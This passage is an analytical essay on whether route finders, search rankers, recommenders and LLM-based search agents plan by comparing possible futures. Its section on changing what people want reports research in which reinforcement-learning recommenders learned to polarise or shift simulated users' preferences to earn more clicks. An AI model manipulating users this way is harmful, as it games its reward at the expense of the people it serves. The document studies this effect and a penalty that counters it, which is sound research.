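### Is a path on a map a future?

Even if a program compares two paths, one might deny that it compares two futures, because the map of S, A, B and T doesn't represent time or events. A program that finds the shortest path from S to T may seem to discover a fact about the map, as someone measuring it with a ruler might.

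This objection is right about the algorithm, since nothing in Dijkstra's algorithm itself makes it planning. The same steps could find the shortest chain of acquaintances between two people, by treating each person as a junction and each pair of acquaintances as connected by a road. The algorithm wouldn't be comparing futures then, because nobody is going to travel along the chain.

In a route finder, though, each link stands for something a driver could do, and its number stands for how long that would take. The 8 minutes for S-B-T is a prediction of what will happen if she goes that way, and it can be wrong. This picture of the future is very simple and assumes that the roads will stay as they are, but as McCarthy pointed out, planners normally work with approximations.

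Google offers software developers a service of this simple kind. Google's *Set traffic options* describes a "traffic unaware" mode, which chooses routes using average traffic conditions that don't depend on the time. Its routes may include roads that are temporarily closed. Google's *Specify how and if to include traffic data* says that developers can't set a departure time in this mode. A driver leaving at three in the morning would therefore get the same prediction as one leaving at five in the afternoon. The prediction is crude, and probably a bad one for one of them, but it is still a prediction about the journey.

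### When the roads change during the journey

Suppose the road from B to T takes 3 minutes for cars that enter it before 8:04, and 7 minutes after that because parents are arriving at a school. Our driver leaves S at 8:00. A program that uses the traffic at 8:00 will predict 8 minutes through B and choose that route. But she won't reach B until 8:05, so the journey will take 12 minutes. A program that uses the predicted time for a car entering the road at 8:05 will send her through A, which takes 10. If she had left at 7:55, she would have reached B at 8:00, and the route through B would have been faster.

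To make this choice, a program has to represent when each part of the journey would happen. It predicts when the driver would reach B, then uses that time to work out how long the next road would take. This is much closer to what people usually mean by thinking about the future.

A program that predicts traffic can still do much of the work, including some of the comparing, before anyone requests a route. *Space-Efficient, Fast and Exact Routing in Time-Dependent Road Networks* (Strasser, Wagner and Zeitz, 2019) discusses methods that build an index from the roads and predicted traffic patterns before the start and destination are known. The paper's own method, CATCHUp, uses such an index to find exact shortest paths.

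*ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google predicts arrival times. Google divides common routes into stretches of about 20 short road segments each. A neural network predicts how long each stretch will take for a car that enters it now, and in 10, 20, 30 and 60 minutes. When a driver asks about a route, the software goes through the stretches in order. If it predicts that she will reach a stretch in 12 minutes, it combines the predictions for 10 and 20 minutes ahead. If those predictions are 6 and 11 minutes, it predicts that the stretch will take her 7 minutes. It then predicts that she will reach the next stretch in 19 minutes, and uses that time to predict how long the next stretch will take.

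Their results show why current traffic is not enough. In New York, when they assumed that current speeds would last, the typical error for one stretch was about 42 seconds for a car entering it now and 70 seconds for a car entering it an hour later. Historical averages gave errors of 48 and 52 seconds, so for a car an hour away they were better than current speeds. The neural network did best at both times, with errors of 37 and 47 seconds. (These are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large mistakes.)

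Running Google Maps' neural network for every request would be too slow, so Derrow-Pinion and colleagues store its latest predictions in a lookup table and update them regularly. They found no measurable loss of accuracy when they updated the table as rarely as every two minutes. But the table contains predicted travel times, not recommended routes, so another part of the software can still use it to compare journeys.

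The arrival-time system takes as input a route that another system has already suggested, so by itself it makes predictions without choosing routes or planning. But according to Lau, Google's predictive traffic models are "a key part" of how it determines driving routes. If that is accurate, the predictions help determine which way drivers go. Google also says that its website and mobile app use its most thorough mode, which accounts for current traffic and does "a more exhaustive search of the road network". This mode may still use preprocessing, since Google says elsewhere that the mode leaves out "most" performance optimisations, not all.

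Even with traffic predictions, a program can't consider everything a driver might do. In *Adaptive planning and grid systems*, MacIver imagines someone who has to go ten blocks east and ten blocks north. All the direct routes are 20 blocks long, and a map service will probably suggest going east and then north. MacIver points out that it's better to go whichever way the light is green at each junction, as long as there are still blocks left to go in that direction. No list of turns can express this rule, because nobody knows in advance which lights will be green. The rule beats a route chosen by comparing futures, even though following it involves no such comparison. A service that replans during the trip can recover some of the difference.

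### Learning which routes drivers prefer

Drivers often don't want the quickest route. They may avoid a steep hill or an unpaved road even if taking it would save a minute. A mapping service can add penalties for such roads by hand, but Google's researchers tried to learn drivers' preferences from the routes they took. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from what people do to a reward that would explain it. For roads, the reward is essentially a penalty with the sign reversed, so the best route has the highest total reward.

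*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes the method. Training starts with rewards based on predicted travel times and some hand-tuned penalties. For a trip that somebody made, the program works out which routes the current rewards favour. It then raises the rewards for the roads the driver took and lowers them for the roads she avoided, and repeats this for many more trips.

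Working out which routes have the highest rewards takes the most computation. An older method, MaxEnt, considers all the routes to the destination and gives the better ones higher probabilities. The new method, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, does something similar for a limited number of steps, then assumes that the driver will take the best route from there, which Dijkstra's algorithm can find with little computation. With ten steps, it produced slightly more accurate routes than MaxEnt and trained 70 per cent faster.

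The road network had about 200 million segments, and the training data contained about 110 million trips. The largest model had 360 million parameters, most of them adjustments for individual segments. These adjustments can correct errors in the map. For example, *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) describes a road in Nottingham that Google's data had marked as private because it had a gate. The gate was almost never closed and drivers used the road, so the model learned to send people that way instead of on a long detour.

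Barnes reports an improvement of 16 to 24 per cent in "route match rate", the share of trips where the suggested route exactly matches the one the driver took. For driving worldwide, the share rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent, a relative increase of about 16 per cent. The 24 per cent is for mopeds, scooters and other two-wheelers. Barnes describes both improvements as global, but according to the paper, two-wheeler data were not available worldwide, and it gives results for them in only nine test areas.

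The match rate doesn't measure whether drivers arrived sooner or were happier with the journey. About half of the suggested driving routes differed from the ones drivers took, though a single side street could be enough to prevent a match. Most of the improvement seems to come from learning drivers' preferences at all, rather than from the new method. In the nine test areas, the new method matched 50.3 per cent of driving routes, while the best version of MaxEnt matched 50.1 per cent.

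*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* describes learning a reward for each road instead of a policy, a choice that matters for whether the service plans. A policy would give the next turn for every junction and destination, and a program could follow it without comparing any routes. But the paper points out that a policy stored as a table needs separate entries for every destination. With 200 million possible destinations, it would be 200 million times the size of a table of rewards. A neural network could make the policy smaller, but the service would have to run it at every step of every route. The researchers instead compute the rewards in advance and store them. When a request arrives, a graph search finds the route with the highest total reward.

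The program represents where each road leads and which sequences of roads would get the driver to her destination, even if these rewards are not about the future. A road's reward may be high just because many people have driven down it, and a route's total reward does not predict anything the driver will experience, unlike an estimate of "8 minutes". This makes the evaluation harder to interpret, but the program has learned from other people what to prefer, as planners often do.

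The 2023 system used travel times that did not change with current conditions. The researchers wanted to use the 2021 arrival-time predictions but had not yet done so, for engineering reasons. It is unclear what has changed since, or whether the 2021 or 2023 model is still in use, because Google's 2026 announcements are mostly about what users see. WTOP News' *Google overhauls its Maps app, adding in more AI features* (2026) reports that a new display is supposed to explain the pros and cons of different routes more clearly. BGR's *The 4 Best New Features Added To Google Maps In 2026* (2026) describes predicting congestion before it forms as an improvement, although Lau had already described it in 2020. Google's *Introducing new routing features* announces routes with live traffic and chosen departure times for other companies' AI assistants.

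### Which route finders plan?

On the four-junction map, Dijkstra's algorithm meets all four conditions. It represents going through A and going through B, predicts when the driver would arrive by each, treats the earlier arrival as better, and returns the better route. The same number serves as both prediction and evaluation, but the two can be separated. If the driver hated school traffic, the program could still predict 8 minutes through B but rank that route below the one through A.

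The other designs differ mainly in how much comparing they leave until a driver asks:

| Design | What it compares at query time | Does it plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra's algorithm | Times for partial and complete routes | Yes |
| A* | The same, with lower bounds for routes it doesn't finish | Yes |
| Contraction hierarchies and hub labels | Journeys that it assembles from stored parts | Yes, with some of the work done earlier |
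| Table of travel times | The total time after each possible first move | Yes, but it looks only one step ahead |
| Table of first moves | Nothing | Not at query time |
| Routing on predicted traffic | Journeys whose times depend on when the driver reaches each road | Yes, with a better model if the predictions are good |
| Search using learned rewards | Total rewards of routes | Yes |
| Learned policy that gives only the next turn | Nothing, unless it simulates journeys internally | Probably not |

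These conclusions use Carlsmith's loose sense of planning. His strict sense requires a system to get better because of its simulations. Dijkstra's algorithm doesn't plan in that sense, because it keeps nothing from one run to the next.

Preprocessing comes closer to strict planning. Suppose a service has to answer within a thousandth of a second. At the speeds reported for North America, Dijkstra's algorithm would take thousands of times too long, but a program with stored shortcuts would finish easily. Comparing routes in advance and saving the results would let the service give good answers that it couldn't give before. It would be strange if this made the service dangerous, since it would only be finding the same routes faster. Training on drivers' trips also improves later routes, but that improvement depends on new information about drivers as well as on simulation.

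It is therefore reasonable to say that Google Maps plans driving routes in the loose sense. Google says it searches the road network in response to a request and uses predicted traffic to choose between routes, which is enough to meet the four conditions. Google hasn't published the whole system, so Maps may answer some requests without comparing routes at query time, for example by reusing a route it has just computed for somebody else.

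## Does ranking search results or recommending videos involve comparing possible futures?

Suppose someone whose kettle is full of limescale types "descale kettle" into a search engine. An old-fashioned engine that only matches words would answer in four steps:

1. Before anyone searches, the engine builds an index, which lists the pages that contain each word. In a tiny index, "descale" might appear on pages 2, 5 and 9, and "kettle" on pages 2, 3, 9 and 14.
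2. When the query arrives, the engine retrieves candidates. It looks up both words and keeps the pages that are on both lists, which are 2 and 9.
3. It scores the candidates. A page gets more points for using the words often, and "descale" earns more than "kettle" because fewer pages contain it. Say page 2 scores 7 and page 9 scores 5.
4. It sorts the candidates by score, so page 2 comes first.

The engine compares two options to determine its output, but it doesn't represent what either would lead to. Page 2's score of 7 measures how well its words match the query, and the score would be the same if the engine never showed the page to anyone. Text matching therefore isn't planning. The engineers may have chosen the scoring formula because they predicted that people would be happier with pages that score well, but the engine doesn't make that prediction itself.

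Some scores look more like predictions, but they don't depend on how the engine orders its results. Stray and colleagues mention PageRank, an algorithm that used to set web search apart from recommendation. It scores a page by the links that lead to it, giving more weight to links from high-scoring pages. The score can be understood as the share of time an imaginary reader would spend on the page if she followed links at random and sometimes jumped to a random page. Her browsing resembles a simulated future, but she never sees the search results, so her behaviour is the same whichever order the engine displays. A program might also predict what grade a human rater would give each page. This is a real prediction, but the grade is the same whether the engine puts the page first or fiftieth.

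### When the score is the chance of a click

Search engines also use records of what people do with the results. According to Stray and colleagues, a leaked list of signals from the Russian search engine Yandex includes how often people click on a page for a given query. They add that if someone clicks on a result and comes straight back, the result probably wasn't what she was looking for.

Suppose an engine uses such records to predict the chance that this searcher will click on each page if it comes first. It predicts 0.30 for page 2 and 0.40 for page 9, so it now puts page 9 first. The 0.40 is the predicted chance of a click that can happen only if the engine shows the page. Clicks could not disprove the page's text score of 5, but they could show that the 0.40 was a bad prediction, for example if the engine showed page 9 first to a thousand similar people and only 150 clicked.

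Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, describe recommenders in the same way. The system chooses the item with the best predicted response, and they write the probability of a response as P(O | do(A = a)), where a is the item shown and O is the user's feedback. As with the coast road to the ferry, past records can mislead. If a service has shown a fly-fishing video almost entirely to anglers, their clicks don't reliably predict how other people would respond.

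Ranking by predicted clicks therefore meets all four conditions. The candidates are the options, each may lead to a click, a more likely click counts as better, and the order depends on the comparison. It only just meets them, because the future it represents is a single event a few seconds away. But if a lift controller that predicts waiting times plans one step ahead, so does this engine.

A search engine's output is a whole page of results, and ten results can go in 3,628,800 different orders. A program that sorts by score doesn't examine these orders one at a time. If moving down the page reduces every result's chance of a click by the same proportion, it doesn't have to, because sorting gives the order with the most expected clicks. Sorting is a shortcut like the ones in route finding, and it goes wrong when results affect each other. If the two best pages are nearly identical, someone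 who has read the first has no use for the second, but a program that scores each page separately will still put both at the top.

### Two videos and a longer view

Recommenders also retrieve candidates and then rank them, usually without a search query. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) describes a popular method called a two-tower model. One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each item in the catalogue. The program retrieves the items whose numbers best match the user's. A slower model then ranks only these candidates, because running it on the whole catalogue would take too long. Like a route finder that ignores minor roads, such a recommender never considers most of the catalogue, but it can still compare what the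 remaining videos would lead to.

Suppose two videos are left. Video A has a sensational title, so people are more likely to click on it but less inclined to come back to the site. If a click is worth 1, the service might expect the following:

| | Click now | Value of later visits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 0.30 | 2.0 | 2.30 |
| Video B | 0.20 | 2.5 | 2.70 |

A myopic ranker puts A first because it counts only the next response, while a long-horizon ranker puts B first because it also counts the later visits.

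At least three kinds of program could put B first. One simulates what the user would do in the weeks after seeing each video and adds up the results. Another predicts the click, looks up a stored value for later visits, and adds the two. A third has only the totals, 2.30 and 2.70, and picks the larger. We couldn't tell them apart by watching this one recommendation.

The first program clearly plans. The second looks one step ahead and relies on a stored value for the rest, much like a person who plans part of a journey and drives the rest by habit. The third simulates nothing, but someone could still argue that it plans, because 2.70 is a single number that forecasts what B will lead to, just as a predicted arrival time is a single number that forecasts what a road will lead to.

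However, an arrival time only predicts what will happen, whereas 2.70 combines a prediction with a judgment of how good the outcome would be. Suppose the company is about to close the site and decides that later visits should count for only a tenth as much. The second program can recalculate at once and switch to A, which now gets 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, while B gets 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45. The third can't do this, because its totals don't show how much came from later visits. Like other systems that rely only on stored values, it needs retraining first, so it doesn't seem to plan.

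The myopic ranker therefore plans one step ahead, while a program that accounts for longer-term effects may not plan at all. This seems odd, but an experienced driver can likewise plan less than a learner does.

Services sometimes recommend a video partly to find out whether the user likes that kind of video. Stray and colleagues say that the TikTok feed and YouTube's homepage mix such experiments with safer choices, while Google Search is mostly designed on the assumption that people know what they want. Experimenting needn't involve planning, since a program could show a random video one time in twenty without predicting anything. But if it chose the video by estimating how much the user's reaction would improve its later recommendations, it would be comparing futures in which it had different information about the user.

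### How far ahead do real recommenders look?

Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) claim in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* that most research, and "most practical recommenders of any import", focus on local, myopic optimisation. By "local" they mean that a recommendation to one user ignores its effects on everybody else. All three worked at Google Research, so they were in a good position to know, but the claim is their judgement, not a survey result.

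A myopic system can also make its own users worse off. *Recommender Ecosystems*, a shorter version of the paper, gives an example in which five users prefer one creator and three prefer another. A creator who gets fewer than four users in a period leaves the site. If the recommender gives everyone their favourite, the second creator leaves, and those three users are left with the first. Sending the second creator one of the other five users, who hardly minds which creator she gets, would keep both on the site. To find this solution by planning, a recommender would have to predict what creators will do as well as what users will click on.

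More recent papers also describe myopic ranking as normal. In *RecoMind*, Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) call traditional recommenders "greedy one-step models". The usual way to make a recommender look further ahead is reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximize total reward over a series of actions. Ben Ayed and colleagues say very large services still rarely use it. In 2026, Matveev and colleagues described the training of two-tower retrievers as typically myopic.

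According to Matveev and colleagues, two existing recommenders, OneRec and OxygenREC, use reinforcement learning in training, but this mainly makes their choices agree with those of a ranking model rather than optimising long-term reward. So we can't conclude that a recommender looks far ahead just because a company says it used reinforcement learning. Even when long-term results are the aim, the method may not achieve them. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) reports that two standard algorithms, TD3 and DDPG, did reasonably well on reward per round in two test environments but much worse on total reward and on how long the interaction lasted.

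*RecoMind* gives an unusually clear account of a long-horizon recommender with real users. Its authors, who work at Pinterest, built it in stages:

1. They trained a one-step model on 700 million video sessions. It predicts whether a user will save a video, watch it, watch at least ten seconds of it, hide it, or leave.
2. They used this model as a simulated user. A program recommended a video, the model predicted the reaction, the program recommended another, and so on until the model predicted that the user would leave.
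3. From many such sessions, a second network learned to give each video one number, which estimates the total reward from the rest of the session if the service shows that video now. The reward for each video was the predicted chance of a save.
4. When a real user arrives, the service scores the candidates with the second network and shows the ones with the highest numbers.

In a live test on 40 million users, Ben Ayed and colleagues compared this system with one that ranked videos by the predicted chance of an immediate save. Users of the new system watched 8.85 per cent more videos and saved 3.69 per cent more. The number of videos they watched for at least ten seconds was 15.81 per cent higher. These are large gains for a change in ranking alone, though they might have been smaller against a system that combined several predictions of immediate responses instead of using only saves.

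RecoMind uses simulated users only in training. At query time, it resembles the program that stores only totals. The one-step model predicts saves and hides separately, so a company that decided hides matter more could reorder the videos at once. The second network gives only the combined number. Any planning took place in training, as with a table of first moves. A similar network trained only on records of real sessions would involve no simulation.

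RecoMind's time horizon is also shorter than "long-term" might suggest. In training, a reward counted for 25 per cent less with each video that came before it, so a save five videos later was worth 0.24 of an immediate one, and a save ten videos later only 0.06. Visits on later days didn't count at all, and Ben Ayed and colleagues leave those for future research.

Most large recommenders therefore probably plan one step ahead at most, but there are exceptions. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) already described optimising for long-term engagement as a growing trend, citing work led by YouTube and Meta. Companies publish little about their current systems, so it is hard to say how common the exceptions are.

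### Simulating a listener before choosing a song

Matveev and colleagues tested a recommender that simulates its users at query time. It recommends music, and they trained it on a public dataset of five billion interactions. One model proposes songs. Another, the feedback model, predicts whether the listener would like each song and how much of it she would play. To choose the next song, the program does the following:

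1. It imagines playing a song and predicts the listener's response.
2. It adds that song and response to her history, imagines another song, and continues until it has a sequence of eight.
3. It produces several such sequences and adds up the predicted reward of each. A like is worth 1 and a full listen 0.1, and later rewards count for a little less.
4. It recommends the first song of the best sequence.

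This is planning in the same sense as a chess program's search, because the program's choice of the first song depends on what it predicts about later ones. Suppose the best sequence starts with song X and has a total of 1.9, partly because the program predicts that the listener will like the fourth song. The best sequence starting with song Y has a total of 1.5. Without the predicted like, X's total falls to about 1.17, and the program recommends Y instead.

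Simulating more sequences raised the predicted reward for every model tested. One model had learned only from songs that people liked or played to the end, so its training was short-sighted. With enough simulation, its predicted reward was slightly higher than that of the model trained for long-term reward. A system can apparently make up for such training by looking ahead when it chooses what to recommend.

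Matveev and colleagues caution that the improvement might not carry over to real people, because the same feedback model picked the best sequence and scored it. That model is also far from perfect. It predicts likes much better than chance, but likes are hard to predict because people like only about 1 per cent of the songs in the data. All the tests used recorded data, so nobody knows yet whether listeners would be happier.

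### Can a recommender gain by changing what people want?

A recommender that counts later clicks can sometimes get more of them by changing its users. Suppose a reader clicks on left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and on right-wing ones with probability 0.1. A service that shows her 30 left-wing articles can expect 12 clicks. Now suppose that seeing eight right-wing articles would annoy her enough to raise her chance of clicking on left-wing ones to 0.75. If the service showed her those eight first, it could expect 0.8 clicks from them and 16.5 from the 22 left-wing articles that followed, for a total of 17.3.

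Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a program would learn to do this. They simulated five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and gave each user thirty recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. In the simulation, articles from the opposing side made left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on research suggesting that seeing opposing views on social media can polarise people, but they say their version is greatly simplified.

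The program learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation. With left-wing users, it recommended centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed the type of user. It recommended mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter, then left-wing ones for the rest. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it gave the centrist what he already liked. It used the same strategy on four users who were not part of its training.

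The program had no representation of anybody's opinions, although its behavior looks like a scheme. It only counted how many articles it had shown from each source and how many the user had clicked on. During training, clicks on left-wing articles became more common after a run of right-wing ones, so the estimated value of showing right-wing articles early went up. When it later made recommendations, it chose actions by these learned values, without simulating a future in which the user was angrier.

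The steering therefore doesn't show that the program plans. Kasirzadeh and Evans define the exploitation of user tampering by asking whether the same training would have produced different recommendations if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. That is a good test of whether a program has learned to exploit its influence, but it concerns how the program came to behave as it does. A program can meet this test without comparing any futures when it makes a recommendation. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) makes a similar point about an online shop, where a recommender could learn to shift customers' preferences to increase sales even though nobody intended it to.

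The polarising strategy wasn't necessary for a high reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a simple rule that picks sources at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever has done best, and it earned about as much. Yet when they retrained the program several times, it repeatedly learned the polarising strategy.

Carroll and colleagues found a similar effect in a different simulation, which also included a myopic recommender. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle. These preferences gradually shifted to suit the content users expected to see. Users with preferences in some parts of the circle chose more consistently, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. The long-horizon recommender earned an average engagement score of 7.49, compared with 5.71 for the myopic one. But when Carroll and colleagues judged the same choices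 by users' initial preferences, the long-horizon recommender scored −0.08 and the myopic one 1.99.

The myopic recommender also changed people, though less. Keeping a system myopic removes the incentive to change users to get later rewards, but what it shows them still affects what they want next.

These results show that such steering is possible, but not how often it happens. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a recommender could score better by changing its users, and they noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence recommenders have in practice. Live tests of engagement can't settle that question. RecoMind's users watched more videos for at least ten seconds, which could mean that they got better videos or that their tastes changed. Better videos seem the more likely explanation when the system looks only a few videos ahead, but the test didn't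 measure preferences.

A recommender can be dangerous even if it doesn't represent how its users might change, because it can still change them. In that case, its designers have no prediction to inspect. Carroll and colleagues propose a remedy that depends on having such a prediction. They trained a model to predict how people's preferences would develop under a new recommender, and used it to penalise recommenders in training for moving users away from their initial preferences or from how those preferences would have developed with random recommendations. For a long-horizon recommender trained on simulated users, adding the penalty lowered the engagement score from 6.40 to 5.48 and raised the score by users' initial preferences from −1.24 to 5.61.

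## Do search and map services built on language models plan?

*Towards AI Search Paradigm* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduces a design for a search service with the question of who was older, Emperor Wu of Han or Julius Caesar, and by how many years. A search engine that ranks pages can find a biography of each man, but there may be no page that compares their ages, so the reader has to look up two dates and subtract. The proposed service would look up the dates and do the subtraction itself. Li, Cai and colleagues work at Baidu, the Chinese search company, and call their design a blueprint, so Baidu's own search engine may not work exactly this way.

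The design has four modules, the Master, Planner, Executor and Writer, which run on large language models (neural networks that have learned to produce text). They answer the question as follows:

1. The Master estimates how complex the question is. If someone only asked for Emperor Wu's name, the Writer could answer from what its model already contains. A question about today's weather in Beijing would also need the Executor, to look it up. The question about ages needs the Planner as well.
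2. The Planner receives the question and a short list of tools, usually about a dozen. It splits the question into three subtasks, which are to search for Wu's birth date, search for Caesar's, and calculate the difference. It assigns a web search tool to each search and a programming tool to the calculation.
3. The Executor carries out the subtasks. It can run the two searches at the same time, but the calculation has to wait for both dates. If a search doesn't turn up the date, the Executor rewords it and tries again, and if a tool stops working, it switches to a similar one.
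4. The Master checks the results. If a subtask has failed, the Planner rewrites that part of the plan and keeps the rest.
5. The Writer produces the answer, which is that Wu was older by about 56 years.

Li and colleagues report that a simpler system got this question wrong. It searched once, gave the results to a language model, and answered "Emperor Caesar". The question contains two names but no birth dates, so the search didn't find them.

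A ranker scores each page against the question, whereas the Planner specifies how several steps fit together, including what each step needs before it can start and what sort of data it should return. This also affects the choice of tools. To work out what five ounces of gold and a million Amazon shares are worth in Chinese yuan, for example, the service needs a gold price, a share price and an exchange rate. If it picked the tools that best matched the question, it might get three share-price tools and no exchange rate. Li and colleagues therefore train their tool retrieval to find sets of tools that work together.

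### Does splitting a question involve comparing alternatives?

The three subtasks are clearly a plan, and they represent a future in outline, since they specify that each search will return a date. But to meet the four conditions for planning, the Planner would also have to represent another way of answering the question and choose between the two by comparing their expected results. Li and colleagues' Planner writes its whole plan "in a single inference pass" and produces only one, so it has no alternative to compare.

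The Planner might still consider alternatives, though the design doesn't require it to. It first reasons in ordinary text and then turns the result into a structured list of subtasks, so while reasoning it could consider looking for a single page with both dates and reject the idea.

Replanning doesn't require comparing possible futures either. The Master compares a subtask's actual result with the expected one. Similarly, a driver who turns round at a flood on the coast road has changed her plan, but she may never have compared two roads.

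The design does compare plans during training. For each training question, the system produces several plans and gives each one a reward. A plan earns more if the final answer is correct, if users accept the subtasks, if the format is right, and if the subtasks run successfully. The system then scores each plan against the others:

score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

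If two plans earn rewards of 3 and 1, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so their scores are +1 and −1. Training then makes plans like the first more likely. This compares alternatives by results that have already happened, so it is closer to trial and error than to planning. When a user later asks a question, the Planner uses what it learned from those comparisons without repeating them.

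Some questions might not reach the Planner. Li and colleagues discuss storing answers and reusing them when somebody asks the same question in different words, and report that about 31 per cent of queries resemble earlier ones. If the second person to ask about the emperors gets a stored answer, the service has not done any planning for her question.

It would not be hard to build a search service that compares futures. The Planner could write two plans, predict how long each would take and how likely it was to succeed, and run the better one. The tool descriptions in Li and colleagues' design already include some of the information needed, namely each tool's cost and expected response time.

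### What do these services do for users now?

Google's *AI features and your website* explains that AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, may use "query fan-out", running several related searches to develop one response. This shows that the service can take several steps, but not that it has compared different sets of searches.

AI Mode also helps with bookings by searching several reservation sites for available tables, listing them, and linking to the booking page, where the user completes the booking, according to Google's *AI Mode in Search gets new agentic features and expands globally*. PPC Land's *Google Search gets agents, a new search box and Gemini 3.5* (2026) dates the wider US release of this feature to November 2025, and automated telephone calls to local businesses to July 2025. In May 2026, Google promised in *A new era for AI Search* to extend both during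 the summer, for example to finding a private karaoke room for six on a Friday night.

Users can increasingly pay without leaving Google. Search Engine Roundtable's *Daily Search Forum Recap* (2026) for 19 November reports that hotel booking through AI Mode seemed to be rolling out. On 1 December, the site reported that AI Mode's checkout had expanded from the United States to India and Australia.

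Ask Maps can help a user order a Thai noodle dish to collect on her way home. Daniel explains that it finds open restaurants along the route, waits for her to choose one, and puts the dish in her cart. She then reviews and completes the order. In August 2026 this feature was rolling out in the United States with partners including Square and Toast.

These descriptions of the services are mixed with promotion. When Google launched Ask Maps in March, Ramani (2026), in *Ask anything about any place on Maps with Gemini*, promised answers to questions "a map could never answer before". We can't learn from that promise how Ask Maps finds the answers. Google also claims that its new information agents "intelligently reason across information". It describes them as watching the web for changes related to a user's question, such as a new listing for a flat, and sending her an update. A program could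 do much of that by repeating a search every hour and checking for new results. Southern (2026), in *Google Rolls Out AI Mode Information Agents To Ultra Subscribers*, reported in June that subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan could use the agents.

Even an accurate list of steps doesn't show who chose them. A Google engineer could have decided in advance that Ask Maps should find restaurants, wait for a choice and fill the cart. In that case the engineer deliberated, as the designer of a vending machine does. If the software worked out the steps, it may have written only one sequence, as Li and colleagues' Planner does.

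Some services show users a plan before carrying it out. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions OpenAI's and Google's Deep Research products, which search the web at length to answer a question. These products confirm the request or propose a research plan that the user can revise. Seeing the plan lets the user compare it with what she had in mind, whether or not the software compared it with anything.

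Recommenders are changing in a similar way. An ordinary recommender can rank flights and hotels separately, but someone who wants a week's holiday on a fixed budget needs a flight and a hotel whose combined price fits that budget. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys "agentic" recommenders, which use language models to split up such goals, call other programs and revise their suggestions. It places recommenders on a scale from level 0, where they only rank items, to level 6, an imagined society of agents. At level 4, a single agent plans, acts and checks the result.

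Lin and colleagues found that more than 40 per cent of the research papers they reviewed describe level 4 systems, but this is weak evidence of how many services use them. They also stress that many of these systems still end by giving the user a ranked list. Their definition of a language-model agent makes planning optional. An agent that does plan produces a sequence of actions, but the definition doesn't require it to consider an alternative sequence.

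### When a language model writes the specification

Many planning systems divide the work between two programs. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, one program turns the user's request into a specification, a list of conditions the plan has to meet. The other, a planner, then searches for a plan that meets them all.

Suppose a traveller asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8. She would also be happy with a rating of 3.3 if meals cost less than $30 on average, but she doesn't think of this until she sees some actual restaurants. A planner that follows her request will never suggest a restaurant rated 3.4 where dinner costs $25, however well it searches. To make that possible, somebody has to change the condition to:

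rating ≥ 3.8, or (rating ≥ 3.3 and average meal under $30)

Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters on 88 trips with simulated travellers, whose preferences they hid from the software. With the original specification, the planner produced a trip the traveller would accept in 12 per cent of cases. Adding the one right trade-off raised this to 55 per cent. With no conditions at all, the rate was 8 per cent, because the planner had no information about what the traveller liked.

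They then let 14 AI systems revise the specifications. Each system could ask the traveller questions or show her possible trips, with a limit of ten responses. The planner's success rate with these revisions ranged from 10 to 47 per cent. The systems mostly asked questions, and Zhang and colleagues think this held them back, because people often don't know what they would accept until they see it. When the researchers made the same model show trips instead, the revised specifications matched the travellers' preferences better. The travellers were simulated, but in a separate study with 20 people, a majority agreed with the simulation in 11 of 12 scenarios, and the group split evenly in the other.

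The program that writes the specification therefore determines which futures the planner can consider, and it can do so without comparing any itself. The planner that produced these results was Gemini 3.6 Flash, another language model. Zhang and colleagues call it "fixed" because they used the same one for every specification, not because it follows a fixed search procedure. It may have compared several trips or simply written one. A program that went through possible trips and added up the cost of each would be planning even if it stopped at the first one within budget, since a planner can settle for a good enough option.

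With driving directions, it is easier to tell which part plans. Google Cloud's *Build trusted AI agents with Google Maps Platform* lists the mapping and routing service separately from the tools for building AI agents, and Google lets developers connect the two. In that setup, the language model interprets the request and the routing service plans the drive. For example, the language model might take "union station" to mean the one in Los Angeles because the trip starts at Los Angeles Airport. The routing service then calculates the route using live traffic data, which a language model doesn't have on its own.

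"Find me a cocktail bar on my way home" is a harder case because something has to choose the bar. Suppose the language model finds three bars and queries the routing service for the length of the journey home with a stop at each, which comes to 35, 42 and 60 minutes. It recommends the second bar because the user wanted somewhere quiet and the first is noisy. The routing service has predicted the outcome of each option and the language model has evaluated the predictions, so together they meet the four conditions, although neither planned the choice of bar by itself. If the language model had instead picked a bar from its description and requested one route, the service would have planned the drive but not the choice of bar.

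### What would show that a service had compared futures?

The service might tell the user, "I compared three bars, and this one adds only seven minutes to your journey." This is weak evidence that it compared them, because a language model can write such a sentence either way. In Li and colleagues' sample answer about the emperors, the explanation doesn't support the result. The answer states that Wu lived for about 69 years and Caesar for about 56, and that Wu was "therefore" older by about 56 years. The 56-year difference is correct, but it comes from their birth years, 156 BC and 100 BC, while the lifespans given as the reason differ by only 13 years.

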